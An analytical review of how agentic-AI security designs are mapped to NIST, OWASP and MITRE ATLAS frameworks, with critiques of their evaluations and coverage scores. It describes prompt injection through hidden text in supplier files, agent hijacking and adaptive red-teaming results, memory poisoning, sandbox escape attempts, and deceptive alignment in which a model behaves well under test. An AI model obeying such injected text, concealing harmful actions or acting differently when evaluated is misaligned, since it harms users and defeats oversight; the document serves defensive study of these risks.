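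The procurement agent shows how easy it is to match a system to the framework at this level. If the company had never removed the 31 surplus permissions, it could still have named an owner for the agent (Govern), listed its tools (Map), counted its mistakes every month (Measure) and kept a procedure for complaints (Manage). All four functions would have an entry, but the agent could still change contracts. Checking the agent against AC-6 would expose the problem, because its permissions would exceed what its job requires. The framework also divides its functions into more specific outcomes, but Madatha leaves the match at that level to a companion document.

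Madatha tested whether Rel(AI)Build's mechanisms reject bad inputs. They caught all 10 altered files, all 15 agents with tools above their permission level and all 20 dangerous commands. Madatha stresses that these results "carry no information about field effectiveness", since the inputs were built for the detectors to catch.

One of the mechanisms listed under Measure in the table can rate a dangerous change as low risk. It compares an agent's current instructions with an approved version by dividing the number of different words they share by the total number of different words across the two, and treats a result of 0.80 or more as low risk. If an attacker adds one new word to instructions with 100 different words, the result is 100/101, or about 0.99. Yet Madatha's own example of a critical change is a single added option, "--no-verify", which makes a program skip its checks.

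Enforcement of the permission levels also depends on the coding tool. According to Madatha, Claude Code refuses tools outside an agent's list, while Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro enforce little or nothing at that level. The same row under Govern can therefore describe a restriction that is enforced at one company but not at another.

### From a standard to a log entry

Tripathi and colleagues, engineers at Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania, go further than the other two teams by stating what each item of a standard should change while an agent runs and what record that change should leave. The table shows five of the 13 rows in their crosswalk, including one from OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a list of testable security requirements.

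| Item | Effect while the agent runs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF, Govern: accountability | The agent has an owner, a reviewer, a minimum security profile and an approval path | Owner, approver |
| AI RMF, Map: context and assets | An inventory lists agents, tools and classes of data | Asset identifier |
| AI RMF, Measure: testing and monitoring | The system runs tests and tracks refusals and costs | The metric |
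| AI RMF, Manage: risk treatment | The system refuses an action, asks for approval, revokes access or restricts a tool | The action taken |
| AISVS: agentic action security | The system authorizes each tool call, checks its format, isolates it or asks a person | Tool, parameters, decision |

More specific requirements produce more useful evidence. The AISVS row would let an investigator reconstruct a single tool call, whereas an asset identifier proves only that somebody registered the agent.

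The "algebra" in the paper's title is a set of rules for combining policies. Each policy includes a security profile from Low to Very High, a set of permitted tools T, a budget B, a flag h for human approval and a set of records E that the system must keep. When one agent calls another, the stricter profile applies and the rest combine as follows:

T = T₁ ∩ T₂, B = min(B₁, B₂), h = h₁ ∨ h₂, E = E₁ ∪ E₂

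For example, the procurement agent might have a High profile, a 10-dollar budget and an approval requirement, and ask a research agent with a Low profile and a 4-dollar budget for a market price. During the call, the research agent runs under the High profile with a 4-dollar budget and the approval requirement, and keeps both sets of records. Tripathi and colleagues prove that no combination can weaken either policy, so an attacker can't escape a restriction by routing a request through a less restricted agent.

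This protection can make specialist agents less useful. During the call, the research agent keeps only the tools that both agents hold, so if the procurement agent can't search the web, neither can the research agent. Yet agents often call a specialist because it has a tool they lack. A company could avoid the problem by giving the procurement agent web access too, but that would undo some of the benefit of least privilege. The same difficulty applies to P1 in *SentinelAgent*.

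Tripathi and colleagues also define a coverage score, the share of items in a set of standards and threat lists that have at least one matching control. An item counts as covered if a control enforces it, monitors it or only records it, so a control that logs an attack afterward counts as much as one that stops it. They warn that "Coverage is not proof of security" and test the running system separately.

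In one test, the researchers compared their system with a simpler one that checks only the user's role and a list of allowed tools. The workload contained 842 unsafe actions and 1,094 safe ones.

| Result | Simpler system | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped or held | 565 of 842 (67.1%) | 798 of 842 (94.8%) |
| Safe actions stopped or held | 23 of 1,094 (2.1%) | 46 of 1,094 (4.2%) |
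| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Events with complete records | 71.9% | 98.6% |
| Median delay per check | 38 milliseconds | 71 milliseconds |

The comparison favours the new system by design, because an action counts as unsafe if it breaks one of the policy's own rules, including budget and approval rules that the simpler system doesn't have. Of the 798 interventions, 619 were refusals, 121 sent the action to a person for approval, and 58 made the agent save a usable result before its budget ran out.

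Tripathi and colleagues trace the 44 misses to wrong or missing information, such as a document with the wrong label or a tool without a risk tag. Even mathematically sound rules can approve a harmful action if someone described it incorrectly. The system was weakest against attempts to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for running code, and stopped 34 of 43.

The paper reports these results by type of attack and gives none for individual rows of the crosswalk, so they don't show whether the effects listed under Govern satisfy Govern.

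### Rules that produce a mapping

For each design described so far, people wrote the matches by hand. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) wrote rules that a program can apply to any agent. The name refers to a bill of materials, the list of components that manufacturers and software makers keep for a product. *AgentRiskBOM* extends the idea to what an agent may do: its tools and their risk levels, degree of autonomy, memory, credentials, approval steps and logs.

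The program reads this record and lists the kinds of control the agent needs. The paper gives three examples:

- An agent with high autonomy and tools in the two riskiest tiers needs least privilege, human approval, an emergency stop and tamper-resistant logs.
- An agent that keeps sensitive data in memory needs retention limits, logs of what it retrieves, redaction and access control.
- An agent that communicates with the outside world needs approval before it sends anything and a list of permitted domains.

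The procurement agent would trigger the third rule because it emails suppliers. If the company later gave it a lasting memory of contract prices, the second rule would also apply. Running the program again would show this change, while a handwritten table would be out of date until someone updated it.

Dutta and Moharir call these kinds of control "control families", but the categories are their own and have no NIST identifiers. A company that has to report against SP 800-53 still needs to match them to NIST controls. Least privilege is easy to match because AC-6 has the same name. Emergency stop is harder because the similarly named PE-10, Emergency Shutoff, concerns the electricity supply.

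The corpus has 13 documented open-source agents, including the coding agent Aider, the document assistant PrivateGPT and the multi-agent system CrewAI. The rules assigned an average of 2.8 control families to the multi-agent systems and 1.7 to the coding agents. These figures count the control families that an agent's risks call for. The paper doesn't report whether the agents had those controls, so a higher figure doesn't mean better protection.

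The auditability scores come closer to measuring what is in place. They combine signs such as logging, tamper protection for logs, log retention, and control over prompt changes. Coding agents had the highest mean score, 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer from retrieved documents had the lowest, 21.0. Dutta and Moharir conclude that many current agents would leave too little evidence to reconstruct an incident. A company could add its own logging around such an agent, so a low score describes the published project but not necessarily every installation of it.

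To test their program, Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the agents' records, such as adding a tool or switching off logging, and the program identified all of them. They also compared their risk score with a second formula. The two ranked the agents similarly (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is identical order) but gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", in only 46% of cases. Neither test shows whether the rules assign the right controls. The researchers present the results as a way to decide which agents to review first and say that the record does not certify an agent as safe.

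### A mapping presented as validation

Arora and Hastings (2025) make a stronger claim in *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, that their mapping validates the framework they propose. The framework, MAAIS, has seven security layers: infrastructure, data, model, agent execution, accountability, user access, and monitoring. They match these layers to tactics from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that is not a government framework. A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as stealing credentials or taking data out of a system. Their table matches each of 12 tactics to one or two layers, and they write that this evaluation provides validity against an industry standard.

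This validation is a weak test because it could fail only if a tactic matched no layer, which would be unlikely with layers as broad as "infrastructure" and "monitoring".

Individual rows give further reason for doubt. Arora and Hastings match reconnaissance, in which an attacker gathers information about the target, to monitoring and audit, but a company's monitoring can't detect someone reading its public documents. They match initial access to user access and infrastructure, but the dishonest supplier in the false-invoice example needed only to send an email. The table also omits two of the ATLAS tactics most specific to AI, gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on one.

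The exercise has some value as a check for gaps. If the framework had lacked a layer for credentials, the row on credential theft would have revealed it. To validate the framework, researchers would have to build the layers, attack an agent with and without them, and count the successful attacks, much as Tripathi and colleagues did for their own design.

### The six mappings compared

| Mapping | What it relates | Level of the match | What the authors tested |
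|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelAgent (Patil) | Properties of delegation chains and 20 SP 800-53 controls; also ten OWASP risks | Single controls | The design, on 516 scenarios by the same author; the properties that stopped every attack appear in no NIST row |
| AAGATE (Huang and colleagues) | Six groups of platform features and the AI RMF, the EU AI Act and ISO 42001 | Whole AI RMF functions; articles and clauses of the other two | Nothing reported |
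| Rel(AI)Build (Madatha) | Mechanisms for coding agents and the AI RMF | Whole functions | Whether the mechanisms reject 45 bad inputs |
| Policy algebra (Tripathi and colleagues) | Items from several standards, runtime effects and evidence | Functions with a theme, or categories of requirement | The running system, on 1,936 actions, against a simpler system |
| AgentRiskBOM (Dutta and Moharir) | Recorded properties of any agent and kinds of control | The authors' own control families | Detection of 33 changes and consistency of the risk score |
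| MAAIS (Arora and Hastings) | Seven security layers and 12 ATLAS tactics | Whole layers and tactics | Nothing beyond the mapping itself |

In all six cases, the people who designed the system or the rules also judged the mapping. Five teams mapped their own designs. Dutta and Moharir applied their rules to agents that others had built, but interpreted the results themselves. None of the six evaluations had a second expert map the same items independently, so none has a measure of agreement such as kappa.

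Patil asks for attacks written by others, Tripathi and colleagues for independently built workloads, and Madatha for a controlled study with developers. Those studies would test the designs. Checking a mapping takes much less work. A second expert could match Patil's 20 controls to the seven properties without seeing the published table, then compare the results, all within a few days. The AC-4 row would be a good place to start.

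## How much of the risk from agents do existing frameworks cover?

A mapping can only match an agent to requirements that somebody has written, so a mapper who works through the documents will miss any threat they don't address. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure these gaps in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* by comparing 16 frameworks with a list of 193 threats. The best framework gave at least moderate guidance on about two thirds of the threats. They count governance documents, technical guidance and threat lists as frameworks, including two threat lists, from OWASP and MITRE, that also appear in many mappings.

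### OWASP's agentic list and MITRE ATLAS

A threat list describes what attackers or faulty agents might do, but does not specify the safeguards an organisation needs. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative has produced a list of ten risks for agents, in addition to OWASP's list for language-model applications.

| Code | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in outside content changes what the agent is trying to do |
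| ASI02 | Tool misuse | Someone manipulates the agent into using a legitimate tool harmfully |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker exploits access that the agent holds or inherits |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities | An attacker tampers with a plug-in or another outside component |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Ordinary text leads the agent to run an attacker's code |
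| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False stored information changes the agent's later behaviour |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Fake messages misdirect other agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One compromised agent spreads the damage to others |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves a harmful action because the agent presents it confidently |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent pursues aims that conflict with its purpose |

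The procurement agent could face several of these risks. The hidden sentence in the false invoice is a case of ASI01, a malicious update to the PDF converter would be ASI04, and a second agent that pays whatever the first one approves could lead to ASI08. The initiative's other documents recommend safeguards, such as checking each tool call outside the model before it runs and validating everything an agent writes to its memory.

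Nguyen and colleagues count 14 tactics in MITRE ATLAS, each with specific techniques. ATLAS also contains real cases and suggested mitigations. A spring 2025 release added 19 techniques, many of them for attacking generative AI, such as planting false documents where a model will retrieve them. A companion report, SAFE-AI, maps ATLAS threats to SP 800-53 controls.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language-model applications concentrate on the weaknesses of language models, so some attacks unique to agents may be missing. They include OWASP's agentic list in their further reading but do not assess it. They also recommend analysing an agent as a whole system, because security failures often come from the way its parts interact.

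The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly considers ATLAS's coverage of agent coordination incomplete. Cisco adds that ATLAS relies on documented attacks, which makes its entries credible but delays the addition of new kinds of attack. ATLAS also doesn't prescribe controls or governance practices, so organisations have to combine it with another document.

### How the 193 threats were chosen

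Nguyen and colleagues work at Crew Scaler, a small American organisation that is applying for charitable status. They submitted the study to NIST in March 2026 in response to its request for information on agents.

The team first wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. They then had a generative AI model go through it part by part and propose threats, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the candidates, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. They organised the remaining threats into 193 items in nine categories.

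| Category | Items | Example | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | An approval screen shows "Update customer record" while the agent changes a live database | 2.00 (OWASP) |
| Data leakage | 34 | Patterns in network traffic reveal private information | 1.71 (Defense Department toolkit) |
| Injection | 7 | Instructions hidden in a web page pass from one agent to the next | 2.14 (three frameworks tied) |
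| Identity and provenance | 19 | Twenty agents share one database password, so the log cannot show which one read the salary data | 2.16 (OWASP) |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | An attacker plants a false memory that several agents later use | 2.12 (OWASP) |
| Non-determinism | 34 | The same request leads to a different plan each time | 1.68 (Defense Department toolkit) |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | An agent obeys a command from another agent that it would refuse from a person | 2.09 (ATLAS) |
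| Timing and monitoring | 12 | Each agent keeps its own log, and no log shows the whole attack | 1.83 (ENISA) |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | An attacker tampers with a plug-in on which the whole process depends | 2.06 (ATLAS) |

Each framework received a score for each item. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. Coverage is the share of items with a score of 2 or 3:

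coverage = (items scored 2 + items scored 3) / 193

OWASP's agentic documents, for example, scored 3 on 28 items and 2 on another 98. They cover 126 of the 193 items, or 65.3%, but only the 28 that scored 3 (14.5%) have a direct and specific mitigation.

### The results

The table shows nine of the 16 frameworks. Values in the last column that Nguyen and colleagues do not state directly are calculated from other counts in the study.

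| Framework | Scored 2 or 3 | Scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 126 (65.3%) | 28 (14.5%) |
| US Defense Department, Generative AI Responsible AI Toolkit | 120 (62.2%) | 9 (4.7%) |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two security specialists at Amazon Web Services | 120 (62.2%) | 6 (3.1%) |
| MITRE ATLAS | 102 (52.8%) | 19 (9.8%) |
| ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), multilayer framework | 98 (50.8%) | 2 (1.0%) |
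| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 94 (48.7%) | 10 (5.2%) |
| Google, guidance on secure agents | 85 (44.0%) | Not stated |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO), AI Accountability Framework | 79 (40.9%) | 0 |
| US Defense Innovation Unit, Responsible AI Guidelines | 12 (6.2%) | 0 |

How the frameworks rank depends on what counts as coverage. The Defense Department's toolkit is far ahead of ATLAS and NIST's framework if moderate guidance counts, but behind both if only direct mitigations count. Moderate guidance, scored as 2, is also a broad category that could include both an auditor's question about traceability and a rule that blocks a tool call. GAO's framework scored 2 on 79 items, although Nguyen and colleagues note that it has no specific technical controls.

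Non-determinism has the weakest coverage, averaging 1.231 across all 16 frameworks, followed by data leakage at 1.340. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time, but most security documents are written for software that behaves the same way each time.

Because the scale starts at 1, these averages are lower than they look. A score of 2 is one point above the minimum and a 3 is two points above, so an average of 1.231 means that between 12% and 23% of the scores were 2 or 3. For data leakage, the range is 17% to 34%.

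Five items scored 1 in every framework. Three concern two specialised planning techniques, and a fourth concerns attacks on limited computing resources. The fifth is a catch-all category called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which no framework could address very specifically.

### Problems with the scores

OWASP's documents cover more than half of at least one category, although Nguyen and colleagues write in their abstract that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category. By their own measure, OWASP's documents cover 65.3% of the whole list, which would be impossible if they covered at most half of every category. OWASP also averaged 2.16 on the 19 identity items, so at least 11 of those items must have scored 2 or 3.

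The statement probably comes from a garbled chart caption. According to the caption, no category reaches an average of 1.6 across the 16 frameworks, the level at which most frameworks would provide meaningful guidance. That average describes typical frameworks and doesn't show how well the best one covers a category. The cut-off is also rough, because memory poisoning's average of 1.578 could mean that anywhere from 29% to 58% of its scores are 2 or 3.

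The way the team built the list probably lowered NIST's result. The prompts required the AI model to explain why each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, so that the list would not repeat what NIST had addressed in the AI Risk Management Framework and two other publications. This made sense in a letter meant to tell NIST what it had missed, but the team then graded NIST's framework on the same list.

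If the list had included 60 more threats, all of which NIST addresses, NIST's coverage would have been 154 of 253, or 60.9%, instead of 48.7%. Nobody knows how many threats were omitted. The filter also let through some threats that NIST names, such as poisoned documents that an agent retrieves, and NIST received high scores for them.

Nguyen and colleagues also assess NIST's AI Risk Management Framework together with AI 100-2, NIST's separate taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Most of the direct matches come from the taxonomy, so the framework would have scored lower on its own. The study assesses the Generative AI Profile separately and puts it in the lowest group.

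Who assigned the scores is also unclear. Nguyen and colleagues say only that they "systematically scored each framework". They don't say how many people took part, whether AI helped, or how often two scorers agreed. The NVIDIA-certified expert reviewed the threats, not the scores. Scoring 16 frameworks on 193 items took 3,088 judgements. Many must have been close calls between 1 and 2, and that difference determines whether an item counts as covered. If a second scorer had lowered 20 of OWASP's 98 moderate scores to 1, its coverage would have fallen to 54.9%.

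The percentages count every item equally. Injection, one of the best-documented attacks on agents, has seven items, so a framework with perfect advice on it would gain only 3.6 percentage points. Data leakage, non-determinism and trust exploitation have 34 items each and make up more than half of the list. Some items are also much broader than others. One, on cost and economic attacks, contains at least 35 separate threats but gets a single score. Nguyen and colleagues describe the threats as plausible but not necessarily confirmed, and don't weight them by likelihood or harm.

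The study is therefore more useful for identifying neglected subjects than for ranking frameworks. Its conclusion that frameworks offer little guidance on non-determinism would hold even if the scores changed considerably, because the gap is so wide, but the difference between ATLAS (52.8%) and NIST (48.7%) might disappear.

It also dates from March 2026, before the Five Eyes agencies published their guidance on agents. The 16 frameworks do not include SP 800-53, and the closest to it is a guide from the Defense Department.

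### The Defense Department's guide

The *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (version 2, July 2025), from the department's Chief Information Officer, maps threats to controls on a large scale and for official use. It takes the threats from ATLAS and the controls from CNSSI 1253, which sets the rules for selecting controls for US national security systems and uses the same control identifiers as SP 800-53. The guide ranks the controls by priority and covers an AI system from purchase to disposal, when staff must securely destroy the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), training data and test results.

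According to Nguyen and colleagues, the guide works best for the infrastructure around a model. They show how several old controls apply:

- SC-28, which protects stored information, extends to the database that holds an agent's memory.
- SC-24 requires a system to fail in a known state, so it applies when an attacker crashes a safety filter in order to get past it.
- CA-7, on continuous monitoring, can reveal attacks that run up an organisation's computing bill.

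The guide received only one score of 3, for attacks on the software that runs and connects an agent's components, and is in the lowest group overall.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the guide's main gap to its threat list, which they think was built around older attacks on machine learning. They argue that no CNSSI 1253 control applies to misleading tool descriptions or to instructions hidden in web pages that an agent retrieves. They add that the guide assumes administrators set access rules in advance, whereas agents may treat something another agent tells them as permission.

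The first part of this criticism goes too far. SI-10, on checking inputs, applies to retrieved web pages if the organisation lists them, and AC-3 limits what an agent can do after it has followed a hidden instruction. But the point about permission is sound. If another agent tells the procurement agent that finance has approved an invoice, and the amount is within the procurement agent's limit, the payment passes an AC-3 check even though the approval exists only in the agents' conversation.

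The guide also shows a weakness of any mapping that starts from threats. Even if the guide matches every threat on its list to the right control, it doesn't cover threats missing from the list.

### Does NIST's AI framework say enough about agents?

Several researchers have criticised the AI Risk Management Framework for lacking detail. Huang and colleagues, who built the scoring system based on ATLAS, call such frameworks "primarily normative". They consider the frameworks useful for setting expectations and guiding oversight, but not as a procedure for assessing a system.

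*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares how eleven laws, policies and frameworks define agentic AI. It finds that NIST's framework has no separate definition, so agents fall under its general definition of an AI system, which covers any machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions. NIST also describes autonomy as a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego object that an agent differs in structure from other AI systems, because a program runs the model in a loop and lets it use tools. They conclude that NIST's approach to testing doesn't work for agents, because testers can't compare an agent's unpredictable series of actions with a single correct answer.

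They are right that the definition gives a company no help in deciding what to test. Their conclusion about testing is less convincing, because the framework doesn't limit tests to single answers and a company can test the predictable parts of an agent. For instance, it can have the procurement agent attempt a forbidden payment 1,000 times and check that the finance system refuses every time. This test cannot show whether the agent will make good decisions about the payments it is allowed to approve.

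Some of the gaps exist because research is missing too. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into 28 categories, based on the part of the agent they concern and how quickly the threat takes effect. Some papers fit more than one category, so there are 144 placements in total. Only nine of these (6.3%) are for slow threats that involve several agents, outside suppliers or governance, although Chu considers such threats among the most severe. An example would be a false memory that one agent stores and another acts on weeks later.

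Seven combinations had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those. None of the benchmarks Chu reviewed tested threats that last beyond a single session. Chu sorted the papers without a second person to check, and warns against relying on any single count to within less than one paper. But even if a few papers moved to other combinations, very few would deal with slow attacks on groups of agents, so a standards body would have few tested safeguards against such attacks to recommend.

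### The case for general controls

The Five Eyes agencies identify gaps in the threat lists, but they do not want a separate set of rules for AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the usual threats. Organisations can therefore apply established principles such as defence in depth, access management and monitoring. NIST's overlay project is based on the same idea.

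On this view, a framework can cover a threat without naming it. Nguyen and colleagues partly allow for this by giving indirect guidance a score of 2.

The password shared by the twenty agents to access the database is an old kind of problem. IA-9, which requires services to prove their identity, solves it if the organisation gives each agent its own identity and lists the database among the services that check it. The only new step is to recognise that an agent counts as a service under IA-9.

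The misleading approval screen is harder to address with existing controls. An organisation can require two people to approve a change under AC-3(2), but the control doesn't specify what the screen must show them. Both could approve "Update customer record" without learning that the agent was about to change a live database. The control helps here only if somebody adds a requirement about what information approvers receive.

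General controls are weakest when a genuine agent misleads another. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which attacks through another agent had a success rate of 82.4%, compared with 41.2% for direct prompt injection. Newer models may resist these attacks better. Proof of identity would not have stopped the attacks through another agent, because the sender was what it appeared to be and the receiving agent trusted it for that reason. Access controls would have limited the damage but would not have prevented the receiving agent's mistake.

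Existing frameworks similarly cover only part of the risk from non-determinism. Non-determinism doesn't affect a tool-call check that runs outside the model, but no general control makes the model choose consistently among permitted actions.

So the disagreement over whether agents need new controls is partly about what a control is for. Existing catalogues cover permissions and record-keeping well, but they are much weaker on whether a permitted decision was sensible. A company that limits an agent to actions where it can tolerate mistakes may need little beyond the existing controls. A company that lets an agent approve invoices needs more, as the false invoice showed.

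Interpreting controls also takes expertise that many organisations lack. A specialist who understands both the catalogue and the agents can tell what IA-9 means for twenty agents, but a small agency may not employ one, and a control that nobody has interpreted covers very little of its risk.

### Berkeley's agentic profile

In February 2026, the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile to supply some of the missing interpretation for the AI Risk Management Framework. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), Nada Madkour and five co-authors argue in the profile that methods centred on the model cannot deal adequately with systems that make their own decisions and pursue sub-goals.

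*Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, Bay Area Science's notice for the launch event, says agents share many risks with other advanced AI systems. The profile focuses on the risks that come from agents acting independently and on ways to assess, manage and reduce them.

The profile's contribution is clearest in the Measure function of NIST's framework, which asks organisations to apply suitable methods and metrics to AI risks and to document the risks they cannot measure. A company with an agent has to work out which methods are suitable. Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk*, a vendor's blog post, describes the profile as detailed guidance on that step. The post lists several risks that ordinary evaluations don't reliably capture, including collusion between agents and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under test while pursuing other aims.

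Deceptive alignment is particularly hard to measure because an agent's deception could produce a good test result. The Five Eyes agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. Such cases fit under rogue agents in OWASP's list, but SP 800-53 has no control that obviously corresponds to them.

The profile is unofficial and voluntary, and NIST did not write it. The Crew Scaler study did not include it among its 16 frameworks, so it has no comparable score. The profile might help the company with the procurement agent realise that it has no test for collusion between that agent and the payment agent, and record this as a risk it cannot yet measure. The company would still need a control such as AC-3 to decide which of the two agents may release money and to prove that the other can't.

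## What can a mapping show about security, and what can it not?

Suppose the company with the procurement agent presents its finished mapping to its board, noting the risks it can't measure, and a director asks whether the agent is now secure. The mapping alone can't show that it is, because the company would have to establish six separate claims to get from "mapped" to "secure". The table lists these claims for one mechanism, the filter that searches supplier files for hidden instructions under SI-10.

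| Claim | For the filter |
|---|---|
| The requirement is relevant | Instructions hidden in supplier files could make the agent do harm |
| The mechanism exists | The company has switched the filter on, and every supplier file passes through it |
| The mechanism works as intended | The filter catches poisoned test files and lets honest invoices through |
| The mechanism withstands an attacker who adapts | The filter also catches files from someone who has studied it and keeps trying |
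| The list of requirements is complete | The agent has no other serious weakness that the mapping leaves out |
| All of this stays true | New models, tools and suppliers have not changed the answers |

A mapping records a judgement about relevance, and the other claims need their own evidence. If each claim had a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the probability that all six were true would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The 90% figure is only an illustration, and security is a matter of degree, but a company can be fairly confident in each claim and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

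### What a mapping establishes

A mapping gives people a shared vocabulary. The company's developers may call the service that refuses contract changes "tool-call blocking", while its auditors call it "access enforcement" and its finance staff call it "the payment limit". Once AC-3 is listed next to that service in a table, all three groups know they are discussing the same thing. A buyer can also ask two vendors for their evidence on AC-3 and compare the replies.

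A mapping also reveals missing safeguards, which a list of existing ones can't do. In the procurement example, filling in the row for SR-3 forced somebody to ask who examines new versions of the PDF converter, and they found that nobody did because the converter updated itself.

A mapping makes design choices easier to trace. Suppose an overnight job keeps failing because the agent's credential expires after 15 minutes, and an engineer wants to extend the lifetime to 24 hours. The engineer can see in the mapping why the lifetime is short and that it comes from the Five Eyes guidance, not from IA-9. The engineer can then have the job renew its credential instead, which keeps the protection.

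Finally, a company can reuse evidence. The log of the test in which the finance system refused a contract change supports AC-3, and the company can sometimes also use it to answer a customer's security questionnaire or support an outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework. Somebody still has to check that the second requirement has the same scope, because a log from one agent isn't enough evidence for a requirement that covers all the company's agents.

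### Weaknesses that remain under full compliance

The best evidence on whether a list of requirements is complete comes from older standards unrelated to AI. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), a study that ran from October 2017 to September 2018, assumed that an organisation met three US standards perfectly and looked for the weaknesses that would remain.

Six researchers independently read the tax standard line by line and recorded every passage that could leave an organisation insecure if followed as written. They kept only the issues they all agreed on. Smaller groups then read the other two standards. Agreement between readers was about 0.8 for each standard, which is high, on a chance-corrected measure similar to Cohen's kappa.

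| Standard | What it protects | Controls | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | Federal tax information | 309 | 81 |
| PCI DSS | Payment card data | 851 | 46 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | Systems that run the electric grid | 79 | 21 |

There were 148 weaknesses in total. Four practitioners who worked with the standards examined 49 of these weaknesses, confirming 36, judging 10 plausible and rejecting three. The sample favoured the most serious issues, so the confirmed share may not hold for all 148. The expert on the grid standard confirmed only one of nine and rated seven as plausible, partly because companion standards cover some of the same ground.

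Some of the weaknesses were omissions. PCI DSS applied its safeguards only to the part of a network that held card data, so a company could pass with no protection on the systems next to it. Version 4 closed this gap. The tax standard let technicians restore a backup without checking whether an attacker had tampered with it.

Other requirements were relevant but harmful. The tax standard required organisations to change passwords at fixed intervals, which encourages people to write them down near their desks. An organisation with no such rule might have made a better choice. About half of the weaknesses in the tax standard were in a section that the tax agency had copied from older versions of SP 800-53, which NIST had since updated twice. A mapping to an outdated release can also repeat old mistakes.

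PCI DSS also gave companies a reason not to use automated monitoring, because assessors had to carry out certain extra checks only where a company used it. Reporting the share of tested rows in a mapping creates a similar incentive, because deleting the row for an untested filter raises the percentage.

Stevens and colleagues examined versions of the standards from 2014 and 2016, and their results are not direct evidence about agents. But those standards had been used and revised for years. Guidance on agents is much newer, and the comparison of 16 frameworks with 193 threats suggests that this guidance has larger gaps.

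### From the record to a working mechanism

A row in a table can also describe a mechanism that nobody maintains. All four practitioners had seen auditors use the standards as checklists, and organisations often fix problems just before an inspection. One payment-card assessor said companies typically assign one or two full-time employees to this for 30 to 40 days beforehand. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, a 2020 study, found a big gap between the standard's text and its enforcement.

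Using a language model to write the record adds a new way for it to be wrong. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), researchers used planted text to corrupt compliance documents written by five models. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights. The source documents were synthetic, so the rates may differ in practice. A company that uses a model to fill in its mapping from suppliers' paperwork should check the rows against the running system.

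A mechanism may work, but against a different problem from the one in its row of the mapping. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through chat, but on an average of 3.77% of those hidden in tools and outside content. The procurement agent reads suppliers' files, so the 0.05% figure, though accurate, would be poor evidence for its mapping.

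### Attackers who adapt

A test with a fixed set of attacks shows how a system handles those attacks, but real attackers can study the system and write new ones. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) measured how much new attacks change the results for agent hijacking, its name for an indirect prompt injection that leads an agent to take harmful actions.

The team used AgentDojo, a public test with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking environments. In each scenario, the agent works on an ordinary task and encounters text meant to divert it to a malicious one. The agents ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest of those attacks succeeded against it 11% of the time.

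CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model. They wrote the attacks using some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The attacks succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks and also worked in the other three environments. A company could have honestly recorded the 11% in its mapping, but it would have learned little from that figure about the risk from an attacker who had studied the model.

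Repeated attempts also raised attackers' average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so a single average also does not show which successes would matter most.

The model in those tests is now two years old. CAISI published a larger study, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, in March 2026. It draws on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each.

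*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks by participants. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

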